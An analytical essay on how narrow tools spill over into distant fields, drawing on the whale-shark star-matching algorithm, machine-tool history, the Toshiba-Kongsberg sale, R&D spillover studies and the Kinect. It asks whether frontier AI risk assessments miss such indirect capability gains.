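# How narrow tools enable distant capabilities, and whether AI risk assessment misses it

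## What is an enabling spillover, and why might an AI risk assessment miss one?

Tools sometimes become important in fields their makers never considered. In 1986 Edward Groth, a physics professor at Princeton University, devised an algorithm for the Hubble Space Telescope programme to match stars between two pictures of the sky. About twenty years later, marine biologists were using a modified version to identify individual whale sharks by the white spots on their skin.

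Chance played a large part in this. According to NASA's *Star-Mapping Tools Enable Tracking of Endangered Animals* (2009), a programmer named Jason Holmberg saw a whale shark while diving in the Red Sea in 2002 and began looking for a better way to track the species. Fewer than 1% of sharks marked with plastic tags were ever seen again. Brad Norman, a biologist in Western Australia, was comparing photographs by eye. Holmberg asked a friend, the astrophysicist Zaven Arzoumanian, for help, and they came across Groth's algorithm.

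The algorithm takes a list of n points and forms all n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triangles among them, so thirty spots yield 4,060. It reduces each triangle to two numbers, the ratio of the longest side to the shortest and the cosine of the angle between those sides. Enlarging or rotating the picture changes neither number. Two triangles match if both numbers agree within the measurement error, and points that appear in many matching triangles are probably the same star, or the same spot. *An Astronomical Pattern-Matching Algorithm for Automated Identification of Whale Sharks (Rhincodon typus)* adds steps for preparing shark photographs. An operator straightens and crops the photograph and paints a white circle over each spot, so that glints of sunlight aren't mistaken for spots, and software then records the centre of each circle. This takes about ten minutes a picture. On sharks whose identity was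 already known, the method matched more than 90% of pairs correctly. Members of the public eventually sent in more than 30,000 photographs, according to SBS's *NASA's star algorithm used to identify and track whale sharks*.

Groth's algorithm is a narrow tool, meaning a machine, instrument or program built to do one kind of task, whether or not it is AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than 100 experts, gives examples of narrow AI systems that rank search results, classify animal species or play chess. It contrasts them with general-purpose AI, which can do a wide variety of tasks.

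An enabling spillover is a gain in what people can do in one field that comes from a tool built for another purpose, as when the biologists used the algorithm. The distance between the two fields is a matter of degree. The jump from stars to sharks was long, but researchers at the University of Central Florida soon made a shorter one by adapting the shark software to match the whisker spots on polar bears' muzzles. Long jumps are harder for risk assessment because a person who already studies a field will probably notice a new use in a neighboring field but may miss a distant one.

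Most AI tests instead measure direct task performance, which is how well a system does a given task. For Groth's algorithm, that would be the share of stars it pairs correctly. It did very well by this standard, remaining reliable even when the two lists had only a quarter of their points in common. But even a very high score would not have suggested that the algorithm could be used on sharks. Arzoumanian told NASA that the adaptation amounted to making "a very precise algorithm a little less precise", so the biologists' version had to relax the precision that astronomers valued. The gain also depended on cheap underwater photography, willing tourists, an online library, and a programmer who happened to know an astrophysicist.

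### Three routes from a tool to a distant field

A tool can affect a distant field through its outputs, through tools that people build with it, or in combination with another system.

A tool's outputs can feed other work. Biologists, for example, put shark matches into population models without needing to open the matching software. Graphics chips, like nineteenth-century machine tools, help build other tools. Engineers designed the chips to draw images, and AI developers now use them to train and run models. Bengio and colleagues give an example of combination, a language model that does better at mathematics once it has access to a calculator app.

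The routes differ in where the gain appears, and so in who could notice it. When a tool's outputs feed other work, the tool does not change, and the gain appears in the results of people its makers may never meet. When people use a tool to build a better one, the gain appears in the second tool, possibly years later, and the second tool may help to build a third. When tools are combined, the gain is hardest to notice for a tester who examines one tool at a time. A calculator cannot read a word problem, and a language model may make a mistake in a long multiplication. Someone who tested each separately would record both weaknesses and miss that the pair can solve word problems that require long multiplication.

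Real cases involve more than one route. For example, Holmberg and Arzoumanian combined the star algorithm with image-processing software and a web database, and the outputs then went into the population models.

### Dual use and transfer within a model

Something is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Usually the task stays the same and only the aim changes. For example, a program that finds software flaws can help an attacker exploit them or an engineer repair them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, therefore recommends measuring whether a dangerous capability also helps defenders. Tests of direct task performance handle dual use fairly well, because a test of how well the program finds flaws measures the same skill an attacker would use.

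An enabling spillover helps with a different task from the one the tool was built for. It need not be harmful, and the shark case is not. It matters for risk assessment when it makes something dangerous easier.

The distinction bears on how *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines the models it proposes governments regulate. The definition covers highly capable foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety. It deliberately excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones, on the grounds that a model optimised for something plainly hazardous leads to harms that somebody intended or at least foresaw, so more targeted rules may suit it better. That reasoning holds when the hazard is part of the tool's purpose, but not when the harm arises two fields away, where nobody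 intended it and perhaps nobody foresaw it.

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* makes a related but different argument. It argues that debates about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost everything people can, draw attention away from nearer threats. Its main examples are systems with expert ability in a dangerous domain and mediocre ability everywhere else. This argument concerns the tasks a system can perform directly, and it doesn't settle whether a harmless-looking tool in one field makes advances possible in another.

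People also confuse enabling spillovers with transfer within a single model. Developers train a language model mostly to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, yet the model can also translate, summarise and complete computer code. Anderljung and colleagues call this range of abilities "surprisingly broad". Training on one skill can unexpectedly improve another, but the improvement stays inside the model, and a tester who tests the second skill will see it. With an enabling spillover, there may be no second skill to test, because the tool does exactly what it did before while other people can do more.

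### How developers assess a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, compares the published policies of twelve developers. The typical assessment has four steps. The developer first writes down threat scenarios, most often help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. It then runs capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do what a scenario requires. Next, it compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or stop; nine of the twelve policies contain such thresholds. If the model reaches one, the developer tightens security against theft of the model, restricts what users can get from it, or, as a last resort,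 halts deployment or development. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers also applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold.

Many thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the other resources they have. Researchers measure it by giving the same task to people with the model and people without it, who might have only the internet, and taking the difference in their results. The measured uplift therefore depends on the comparison group. In the wording that METR reproduces, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares its own with a baseline without generative AI.

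CSIS describes the same idea with a ladder. A novice, a criminal group and a state each start with some rungs in place, such as money, expertise, materials and tools, and the evaluator asks which missing rung the model supplies. The most important rung is the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process, because help with other steps achieves little until that one is solved. A narrow tool that people already have is an existing rung. If both groups in an uplift study can use it equally well, its contribution cancels out of the result. The result correctly shows what the model adds, but not how much the tool had already added or whether anyone had measured that.

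Practice has changed since METR made its comparison. Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the eleven that followed helped shape legislation in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic rewrote its own policy in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. The company now issues Risk Reports that quantify risk across all the models it has deployed (Anthropic, 2026). These reports cover more than a single release, but still only the developer's own models.

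### The blind-spot claim, in three parts

An AI risk assessment could miss an enabling spillover at the first step, when assessors identify threat scenarios. In the text that METR quotes, Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by analysing the "main foreseeable paths" from a model to severe harm. Assessors can't test for a path that runs through a tool from another field unless someone has thought of it.

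Specialists already accept part of this. Bengio and colleagues write that benchmarks and evaluations fail to capture risks from the use of general-purpose AI in new domains and for novel tasks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop with 22 experts and write that a capability evaluation shows whether an ability exists, but not how probable or severe the resulting harm would be. They also warn that looking at capabilities one at a time can make a risk look smaller or larger than it is. But they mostly consider interactions between AI systems, attackers and a target's defences. The claim that a narrow tool in one field can lead to gains in an unrelated field goes further and needs its own evidence.

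The charge that AI risk assessment overlooks enabling spillovers combines three claims:

1. Distant spillovers are common. Counts of how often tools and inventions find uses far from their original field would bear on this. The whale sharks do not, because a striking example is striking whether there are ten like it or ten thousand.
2. Current evaluations do not detect them. One can check this against what developers and outside testers actually measure. The claim would fail if existing tests already register the gain by some indirect way, for instance because participants in uplift studies bring narrow tools with them.
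3. People could anticipate them. The evidence here has to be forecasts made beforehand, with the false alarms counted as well as the hits. Hindsight is a poor guide. Once someone has made the connection between stars and sharks it seems almost obvious, and the whale shark's name in Madagascar, *marokintana*, does mean "many stars". In 1986 a careful reader of Groth's method could have seen that it would match any fixed pattern of points. Getting from there to a fish is another matter.

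Some of these three claims may be true without the others, and the remedy depends on which are true. If distant spillovers are rare, a gap in the evaluations matters little. If they are common and go undetected, but nobody can predict them, no test before release will close the gap, and it makes more sense to monitor how people use new tools after release. Changing the assessments themselves is justified only if all three claims are true.

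## How did machine tools made for one trade come to serve others?

Nineteenth-century American metalworkers depended less on luck than the biologists in the whale-shark case, who got their tool because a programmer happened to know an astrophysicist. Many metalworkers bought cutting machines from firms that wanted to sell the same machine to as many trades as possible, so a method developed for making guns could reach a bicycle factory through a salesman's catalogue or a mechanic who changed jobs.

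The classic study of how machine tools came to serve different trades is the economist Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). *The Development and Use of Machine Tools in Historical Perspective* (Carlsson, 1983) defines machine tools as power-driven machines that cut, form or shape metal. Familiar examples are lathes, milling machines and grinders. Rosenberg wanted to explain why these machines mattered to so many seemingly unrelated industries. Revolvers and sewing machines, for example, serve very different purposes, yet their manufacturers used much the same equipment.

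Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Industries with unlike products come to share the same mechanical problems, so a solution found in one works in the others. Eric Hintz, a historian at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History, points out that forging and milling a revolver's trigger was not very different from forging and milling a sewing machine's bobbin, and that someone who could stamp a bicycle sprocket could fairly easily stamp gears for a car. Shaping metal precisely takes only a few operations, mainly turning, drilling, milling and grinding. Each has recurring difficulties, such as holding the work rigid and keeping the cutter sharp, that are much the same whatever the part is for.

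Convergence made it possible to transfer techniques between trades, and specialised machine builders did the transferring. Until about 1840, Rosenberg notes, American machine builders made many kinds of machine for customers nearby, because heavy machinery cost so much to transport. The Lowell Machine Shop, which made textile machinery, also built locomotives. As late as 1852 the Philadelphia locomotive builder Matthias Baldwin was advertising "All kinds of Machinery furnished to order". Railways then cut freight costs, and a firm could survive by selling a narrow range of machines across the country. Such a firm heard about the problems of every trade it supplied, and it had a commercial reason to offer one customer's solution to others.

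### Two machines from the armories

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. Most parts need several different cuts, and on an ordinary lathe the operator has to stop and change the tool for each. A turret lathe holds several tools on a revolving head, so the operator can swing the next one into place. *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States* (Thomson, 2010) reports that Frederick Howe invented turret lathes at the Robbins and Lawrence armory and that major gunmakers were using them by the 1850s.

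During the Civil War, Howe ran an armory in Providence, Rhode Island, that made Springfield rifles. He asked Joseph Brown, of the local firm Brown and Sharpe, to build turret lathes for the armory. The firm also used the new lathes to mass-produce the Willcox and Gibbs sewing machine, which it was already under contract to make. Brown added a turret that revolved by itself and then a device that fed in new metal rod without stopping the machine. Christopher Spencer, who had worked at Samuel Colt's revolver factory, later developed a turret lathe for sewing-machine bobbins and realised that it contained the basic principle of a fully automatic lathe.

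Next, manufacturers developed new turret lathes to form bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders then used those lathes to make crankpins, as Rosenberg reports from a machinist's memoir. An improvement made for a light, fairly new product thus spread to one of the heaviest and oldest metal trades, so the path from guns to cars wasn't a straight line.

The universal milling machine also started with a request from Howe, who had noticed workers making twist drills, which have spiral grooves, by hand and asked Brown to mechanise the job. A milling machine moves the work past a rotating toothed cutter. Brown's machine could also turn the piece as it moved, which produced a spiral. It could do many other jobs too, and Thomson ranks it among the most versatile of all machine tools. By the mid-1860s Sellers and Bement, two Philadelphia firms that made machine tools themselves, had each bought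 universal milling machines, and Brown and Sharpe's 1868 catalogue carried 68 testimonials and references for the model.

The later steps depended as much on people as on machines. George Fairfield, a former Colt machinist, became president of the Weed Sewing Machine Company in Hartford, Connecticut. In 1878, with sales slumping, he agreed to make fifty "Columbia" bicycles for Colonel Albert Pope. Pope gained control of Weed in 1881, and his business went on to produce bicycles by the thousand and, later, cars. In England, the Coventry Sewing Machine Company was already making bicycles in the late 1860s.

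Henry Leland headed Brown and Sharpe's sewing-machine department and in the mid-1870s persuaded Brown that a universal grinding machine would sell widely. He later became president of Cadillac. Charles Norton, another Brown and Sharpe man, developed the firm's grinders and then left to make heavier ones, which suited car production. His crankshaft grinder reportedly did in fifteen minutes what had taken skilled workers five hours by hand. After 1900 the car industry became the largest customer for machine tools, taking 25 to 30% of output.

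Thomson shows that such moves were common. Of the 106 prominent Brown and Sharpe workers he traced, almost 70% left for other firms, including eleven who went into cars or tractors. Of 29 leading managers and workers at Colt and at Robbins and Lawrence, 27 later worked elsewhere, ten of them at machine-tool firms. Firms often needed someone who knew how to use a machine as well as the machine itself. Rosenberg notes that the typewriter's inventors could not solve its problems until skilled machinists at the gunmaker E. Remington and Sons took it on.

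Nobody planned this sequence, though some people saw that the machines had wide uses. A British commission visited American arms factories in 1853 and admired the gunstock lathe, which Thomas Blanchard had invented to cut the irregular wooden stocks of guns. It reported that the lathe was "capable of being applied to so many branches of manufacture". The lathe had already been used to turn shoemakers' lasts, the foot-shaped blocks on which shoes are made, and in 1849 a court had upheld Blanchard's patent in a suit over that use. But the commissioners could hardly have foreseen bicycle manufacturing, since no one was yet making bicycles in quantity.

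### Wilkinson's boring machine and Watt's engine

In an earlier English case, a product depended much more heavily on a single tool. The ironmaster John Wilkinson patented a method of boring cannon in 1774 and soon afterwards built a machine to bore cylinders for steam engines. James Watt badly needed such cylinders, because if the cylinder in his engine wasn't round, steam leaked past the piston sliding inside it and the engine lost power. In 1776 Watt's business partner, Matthew Boulton, described a Wilkinson cylinder fifty inches across that was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimetre.

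Carlsson judges that Watt's engine would probably have failed without Wilkinson's machine. The engine had been held back by cylinders that were not round enough, and experience gained in making weapons solved that problem. The engine then increased the demand for machine tools. Steam power helped ironmasters make more iron, the growing number of engines used more of it, and manufacturers needed better tools to cut it.

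The case shows that a modest improvement can have a large effect when it removes a bottleneck, though nobody can know whether another ironmaster would have made a round cylinder a few years later.

### The Toshiba-Kongsberg sale

In all these cases the toolmakers were happy for their methods to spread. During the Cold War, by contrast, fifteen governments tried to stop certain tools from reaching the Soviet Union. Their Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or Cocom, kept lists of goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries.

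The machines at issue used numerical control, in which a computer guides the cutter. Carlsson dates its development from 1948. Each axis is an independent direction in which such a machine can move, and cutting the curved, twisted blades of a large propeller requires movement along many axes at once. In 1980 a Soviet trade organisation approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company, which brought in Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied computer controls and software. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) details the two sales that followed.

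| | First sale, April 1981 | Second sale, April 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Four propeller-milling machines with nine axes, each two storeys high | Four propeller-milling machines with five axes |
| Price | $17.4 million | $10.7 million |
| Description given to Japanese officials | A less capable model for a civilian electric-power facility | Drilling machines |
| In place in Leningrad | Two by December 1983, the others later | All four by late 1984 |

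Cocom barred the sale of machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine declared that its machines had two. The Christian Science Monitor's *US ire grows as details of Toshiba Machine affair unfold*, a September 1987 article on Toshiba's own inquiry, adds that the company downgraded the first four machines before shipping them. Kongsberg employees then converted them back in Leningrad.

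The Soviet Union wanted the machine tools because its submarines were too loud. A propeller makes noise by causing pressure changes in the water and when its blades cut through the wake of fittings on the hull. Better-shaped blades are quieter. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) reports that a spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy submariner, had told Moscow that the Americans were tracking its submarines by this sound. The buyers therefore knew they needed quieter propellers before they began looking for tools.

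Accounts of how much quieter the submarines became differ widely. King's College London reports an allegation that the sale made them twenty times quieter. Senator Jesse Helms told Congress that the distance at which NATO could hear them had fallen from 200 miles to 10. Representative Duncan Hunter, who led the House investigation, said the range had fallen by only half.

There is also evidence that Soviet submarines were getting quieter anyway. Soviet shipyards began building Akula-class attack submarines in 1983, and the first entered service in 1984. Wrubel lists the Akula among three new types that were a hundred times quieter than older Soviet submarines, and treats them as the Soviet Union's own advances. Navies settle a submarine's main features well before construction starts, so at least some of this work must have come before the first Toshiba machine was running. Toshiba employees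 who visited the Leningrad factory also said they had seen a French-built machine cutting a "very twisted propeller" suitable for a quiet submarine, though they were defending themselves at the time, so their account warrants some caution.

It is also unclear which of the Toshiba machines mattered. American officials first thought the nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers. Wrubel reports that they later came to believe the five-axis machines had made them, while the nine-axis machines were used for aircraft carriers. If that is right, the relevant machines were not all running until late 1984, which makes it harder to credit them with the quietness of the first Akula. They could still have helped, since a shipyard can replace a propeller on a finished submarine. The sale most likely sped up an improvement that was already under way, but public evidence does not show by how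 much.

The damage estimates reflect this uncertainty. King's College London gives a range from $1 billion to $100 billion. Wrubel cites a cost of more than $10 billion to modify American detection equipment to hear the quieter submarines, and a Pentagon official's estimate that the United States would have to spend $25 to $30 billion over fifteen to twenty years to counteract the Soviet gains. These two figures measure different things, and neither excludes what the Soviet Union would have achieved without the machines. The estimates also came out while Congress was considering a ban on Toshiba's products, when there was political pressure to show great harm.

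Enforcement failed in this case. Cocom had foreseen the military use of such machines and had written the limit on axes into its rules. But it had about a dozen permanent staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year, and it couldn't punish anyone. Each member government had to police its own exporters. Japan's trade ministry approved the false descriptions without questioning them, and a Japanese newspaper later reported that a ministry official had written a memo on ways around the rules. When a former Wako Koeki employee informed on the companies, the ministry investigated but closed the case after Toshiba Machine's staff destroyed documents and lied. In Norway, investigators suspected eight people and had charged one when a two-year time limit on prosecutions ran out, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions*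 (1987).

The Toshiba case is therefore weak evidence that assessors overlook distant uses. It is a case of dual use, since the machines cut propellers in Leningrad, as Toshiba Machine had designed them to do. In the move from guns to bicycles, by contrast, the task itself changed, and no official had listed bicycles as a possible use. It is harder to say whether anyone can list uses that don't exist yet than whether customs officers will enforce an existing list.

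### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Rosenberg's account depends on products that seem very different to buyers, such as guns and bicycles, being made in similar ways. A machine-tool salesman could visit both factories and discuss the same matters, such as cutting speeds and tolerances.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, applies Rosenberg's analysis to computing to ask what happens when that condition fails. He finds that the analysis works quite well in the parts of the computer industry where the main customer is a technologist, but breaks down in the commercial parts, where most of the value has been created. The difficulty there is connecting technical knowledge with commercial knowledge. An engineer who buys a faster chip for a new device can describe the problem in the supplier's own terms, but a bank that wants to change how it handles loans has to work out what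 the computer is for, and the supplier may know very little about lending. Bresnahan finds that this difficulty changes where knowledge builds up, how change moves through the economy and how far firms share technical advances.

A tool should spread easily to a field where people face the same technical problem, as when astronomers and whale shark researchers both had to match patterns of points. It will spread more slowly, or not at all, where somebody first has to invent a new way of working. Carlsson's account of the electric motor fits this. Manufacturers began using motors to drive individual machine tools in 1892, but the full economic benefit took a couple of decades to arrive.

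Thomson checked the history by collecting 773 American patents for metalworking lathes, rather than starting with famous machines. The patents covered every year from 1836 to 1865 and then two years in each decade up to 1921. Between 1900 and 1921 the four leading machine-tool states had 29% of the country's machinery workers but 44% of the lathe patents. This supports Rosenberg's view that people learned to invent by being close to machine-tool production.

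But the patents also show that specialist machine-tool firms took a long time to become the main source of new lathes. Among patents whose likely use Thomson could establish, these firms received only 26% in the two decades to 1865. The rest went to firms that used lathes to make something else, such as screws or guns. The specialists' share reached 66% in the 1890s sample. Early on, then, the typical inventor was a manufacturer solving a problem in his own factory, and sales to other trades came later.

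The patent record has a serious gap because the first milling machines and turret lathes, which spread furthest, were not patented. Company records fill some of that gap, but they come mostly from firms that did well. Thomson warns that Brown and Sharpe, which made less than 3% of the country's machine tools in 1900, may have been highly exceptional.

Historians usually begin with something important, such as the car, and trace its ancestry backwards, so they only come across tools that found a distant use. This method can explain very well how a tool passed from one trade to another, but not what fraction of tools did so, because nobody has counted the tools that stayed in their original trade. Estimating that fraction requires a sample chosen without regard to how things turned out, and statistical studies of spillovers attempt to provide one.

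There were probably many failures. Rosenberg observed in a later essay, *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates. Even the successful toolmakers put a lot of effort into machines that played no part in the development of the car. Pratt and Whitney, which supplied equipment for making guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars, also took on 49 patents for a grain-weighing machine. A good mechanic with the right idea could also fail by being too early. Joseph Brown first tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s, a generation before his universal milling machine, but he found too few customers and made clocks instead.

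## How common are distant spillovers when someone measures them?

Spillovers between related fields are common wherever economists have measured them. When the US government pays for medical research, about half of the company patents that result concern a disease other than the one the money was for. Economists know much less about spillovers between fields as distant as astronomy and whale shark research, partly because most of their datasets cover only one industry or discipline.

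Most of this work also tracks research funding rather than tools. A grant may lead to a new instrument, a scientific finding or a well-trained student, and the figures usually combine these outcomes.

### Counting backwards from successes

In the 1960s two American agencies tried to count where useful inventions had come from and got opposite answers. The Department of Defense's study, Project Hindsight, examined twenty weapon systems. Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with its predecessor and listed the advances that explained the improvement, about 700 in all. Reporting the results in *Science* in 1967, Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson classed 91% of the advances as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 700, were undirected science, which is research done with no practical need in mind.

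The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (TRACES, 1968). Its researchers identified about 340 key events in the history of five innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope. They attributed roughly 70% of these events to research that was not aimed at such products.

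Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each team looked. Hindsight mostly covered the twenty years after 1945, while TRACES went back about fifty years. In the TRACES cases, undirected research peaked twenty to thirty years before the innovation, so Hindsight's window would have excluded most of it. Hindsight also credited only what was new since the previous weapon, so it didn't count older physics that both weapons relied on. TRACES chose products with obvious scientific roots, and each study produced a result that suited its sponsor's budget.

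The physicians Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried to be more systematic in a 1976 article in *Science*. They asked specialists to vote on the ten most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then worked with consultants to pick out 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. The scientists behind 41% of these articles had not been pursuing a clinical goal. When Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat the exercise in 2003, they judged the method unreliable.

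All three studies started from successes, so like the histories of machine tools, they leave out work that led to none. Comroe and Dripps found that 41% of essential articles came from non-clinical work, but we can't work out from that figure what share of non-clinical work became essential to a treatment.

### Following medical grants forward

In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) started with 153,076 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2005, including those that led nowhere, and looked for links to 315,982 life-science patents issued up to 2012. They counted a link when a patent cited a publication that acknowledged the grant. About 43% of the grants had at least one link.

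A grant may not have caused the patents linked to it, because governments tend to put money into promising areas, where companies would be patenting anyway. To get around this, Azoulay and colleagues used a quirk of the NIH's rules. Most of its 27 institutes and centres cover a disease or a part of the body, but the committees that score applications are organised by scientific subject. Each institute has to fund its applications in order of their rank within their own committee until its budget runs out. Near the cutoff, research areas win or miss an extra grant almost by chance. Suppose six applications for cancer research on cell signalling are near the cancer institute's cutoff, and three would be expected to succeed. If four do, the area has received a windfall, and the researchers can check whether more patents follow than in less lucky areas.

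An extra $10 million in funding led to about 2.7 more company patents. When Azoulay and colleagues divided the patents by disease, they found that the same $10 million produced 1.4 more patents in the funded disease area and 2.2 more in other areas. They estimated these figures separately, so they don't add up to 2.7. A second method, which uses all the variation in funding and adjusts for trends in each disease and each science, gives 2.7 for the funded area and 2.3 for others. Other diseases therefore account for between 46% and 61% of the additional patents, depending on the method, and the margins of error are wide.

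Earlier studies looked for effects only on the disease whose research the government was funding, so by these estimates they missed about half the output.

But another disease isn't necessarily a distant field. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a study of cell division in frog embryos. The cancer institute might fund such a study, but it might also help people who study how tissue regenerates. They assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the largest share of the publications it cited. The average linked patent drew on seven institutes, so the boundaries between diseases are blurry. The sample also contained only chemical, drug and medical patents, so it would have excluded a patent for a better camera that an NIH grant had helped somebody design.

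### Measuring distance without citations

Citations capture only the influences that someone recorded. Myers and Lanahan (2022) measured spillovers without them in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*. They studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms, which had to have fewer than 500 employees (Lundquist College of Business, *The Spillover Effect of R&D Funding*). They estimate that for every patent the recipients produced, other inventors produced three more. Sixty percent of these spillovers occurred within the United States, and many were in technical areas substantially different from those the grants targeted.

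The luck comes from states that automatically top up a federal grant, whatever the project's merits. Two technologies can receive the same amount of federal money, but one gets more in total because its firms happen to be in one of those states.

The National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* explains how an earlier version of the work measured technical distance. Each year the department publishes about sixty topics describing the technologies it wants firms to develop. The patent system sorts inventions into narrow classes, 10,378 of them in this sample. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of each topic with the abstracts of earlier patents in each class. A topic and a class got a high similarity score if they shared many words that were rare elsewhere. The researchers then checked whether patenting in a class rose when money went into topics similar to it, no matter who held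 the patents. If one firm used its grant to develop a sensor and a second firm built on it, the second firm's patent would count even if neither firm cited the other.

When they counted only patent classes that closely matched a funded topic, other American inventors produced about 0.5 patents for each one by a grant recipient. When they also counted loosely matched classes, the figure rose to 2.5, and the public cost of one additional patent fell from about $2.3 million to $0.3 million. So most of the extra patents were in classes that resembled the funded topic only loosely.

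The exact multiplier is less certain. The 2022 article estimates three patents by others for each patent by a grant recipient. In another version, Lanahan and Myers attribute roughly 80% of the net patents to inventors who received no grant, which makes the ratio four to one. The method can also miss distant spillovers. Even at the loosest setting in the earlier version, about half of the patent classes matched no funded topic, so no patents in those classes could count as spillovers. And because the link between grant and patent is statistical, the estimates don't show which inventions spread to which fields. Measuring and testing instruments received more of the money than any other broad class, so some of the effect probably comes from new tools, but the estimates don't separate it out.

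*On the Importance of Geographic and Technological Proximity for R&D Spillovers*, an older working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, uses data on individual firms and finds the largest spillovers between firms working on similar technologies. Physical distance had no apparent effect on spillovers within a narrow technical group, but it weakened spillovers between groups.

The two findings are compatible because there are many more distant fields than close ones. If a tool has five close fields that each gain two patents, and a thousand distant fields that each have a 1% chance of gaining one, the expected total is ten patents in each group. Half the tool's expected effect would be in distant fields, but someone who checked only one of them would have a 99% chance of finding nothing.

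These rates could well be lower for commercial tools that a company builds for its own customers. In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Dyèvre (2023) used seventy years of data on American firms and their patents. He found that patents from publicly funded research were more likely than private ones to open up new technical fields, and that they drew citations from a wider range of patent classes.

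### What happened when researchers got hold of the Kinect

One commercial product that did spread a long way was the Kinect, which Microsoft launched in November 2010 as an accessory for its Xbox games console. It combined a camera, a depth sensor and software that followed players' movements, so they could control a game without holding anything. It cost about $150, while researchers were paying $10,000 to $20,000 for depth-sensing cameras.

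Microsoft did not intend the Kinect for laboratories. On launch day Adafruit, a company that sells electronics kits, offered a $1,000 prize for software that would let other devices read the Kinect's data. Microsoft said it would work with law enforcement to prevent tampering, and Adafruit doubled the prize. Héctor Martín, a Spanish student who didn't own an Xbox, won the prize a week after the launch. Microsoft soon dropped its opposition.

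Before the Kinect, researchers who wanted a computer to follow movement in three dimensions had to write much of the software themselves. The Kinect did a large part of that work for them. Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, treat its arrival as a natural experiment because it surprised both the researchers and Microsoft. They searched a large database of publications in computing and electrical engineering and found 12,549 people who had published on motion sensing before the launch and 9,590 who first did so afterward. They matched both groups with researchers who had similar earlier records, then compared how their output changed between 2007–2010 and 2011–2014.

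To track subjects, they ran a program that identified about fifty topics, each a set of words that tend to occur together in abstracts. They treated topics that shared fewer words as further apart. The table gives the changes relative to the matched researchers.

| | Already in motion sensing | Newcomers | Newcomers, without their motion-sensing papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | +9% | +65% | +36% |
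| Different topics covered per year | +5% | +43% | +21% |
| Shift in topics from year to year, weighted by distance | +7% | +66% | +22% |
| New co-authors per year | +5% | +59% | +30% |

The newcomers' output rose from 1.07 to 1.68 papers a year, while their counterparts' fell from 1.09 to 1.02. One newcomer, who had worked on sound waves, began using sound and video together to study seizures in infants. A researcher already in the field adapted image-analysis methods to diagnose malaria and identify tumours.

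The newcomers' figures almost certainly overstate what the Kinect would have done for a typical researcher. Furman and Teodoridis define newcomers as people who went on to publish on motion sensing, and anyone who successfully enters a new field is likely to have more papers and topics than a colleague who doesn't. Matching on earlier records can't fully correct for this, because the decision to enter came later. But the gap opens right after the launch, which is good evidence that the Kinect had some effect.

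Only about 6% of the sampled researchers who had been outside motion sensing took it up, while 160,845 did not. Some of that 6% would have moved into the field anyway. Among authors new to the database, the share who entered with a motion-sensing paper rose from 1% in 2010 to 2.5% in 2014.

The study also can't establish why the Kinect spread. The device automated difficult work, but it was also very cheap and extremely well publicised, and Furman and Teodoridis acknowledge that they can't fully separate these explanations. They note that archaeologists also took an interest in the device, but their database covers computing and electrical engineering, so it would miss most of those archaeologists' papers.

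Furman and Teodoridis chose the Kinect because scientists were already known to have repurposed it, so their study shows how large a spillover from a single tool can be, but not how often one occurs. They also cite comparable gains from other research tools. Work that refers to biological materials rose by between 50% and 125% once public collections began to supply them, and open access to certain laboratory mice increased research citing their use by 22% to 43%. These figures measure how much people used the tools, but not how far from the original field they used them. Studies of the protein-structure program AlphaFold can address that question more directly.

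### What patents and papers leave out

A lot of useful knowledge spreads without leaving a record. Azoulay and colleagues point out that direct citation links miss ideas exchanged at conferences and companies' hiring of people trained on grants. They partly make up for this by also counting patents in related areas, which gives their 2.7 figure. Citation analysis would also have missed much of the machine-tool trade, because it had unpatented turret lathes and mobile workers.

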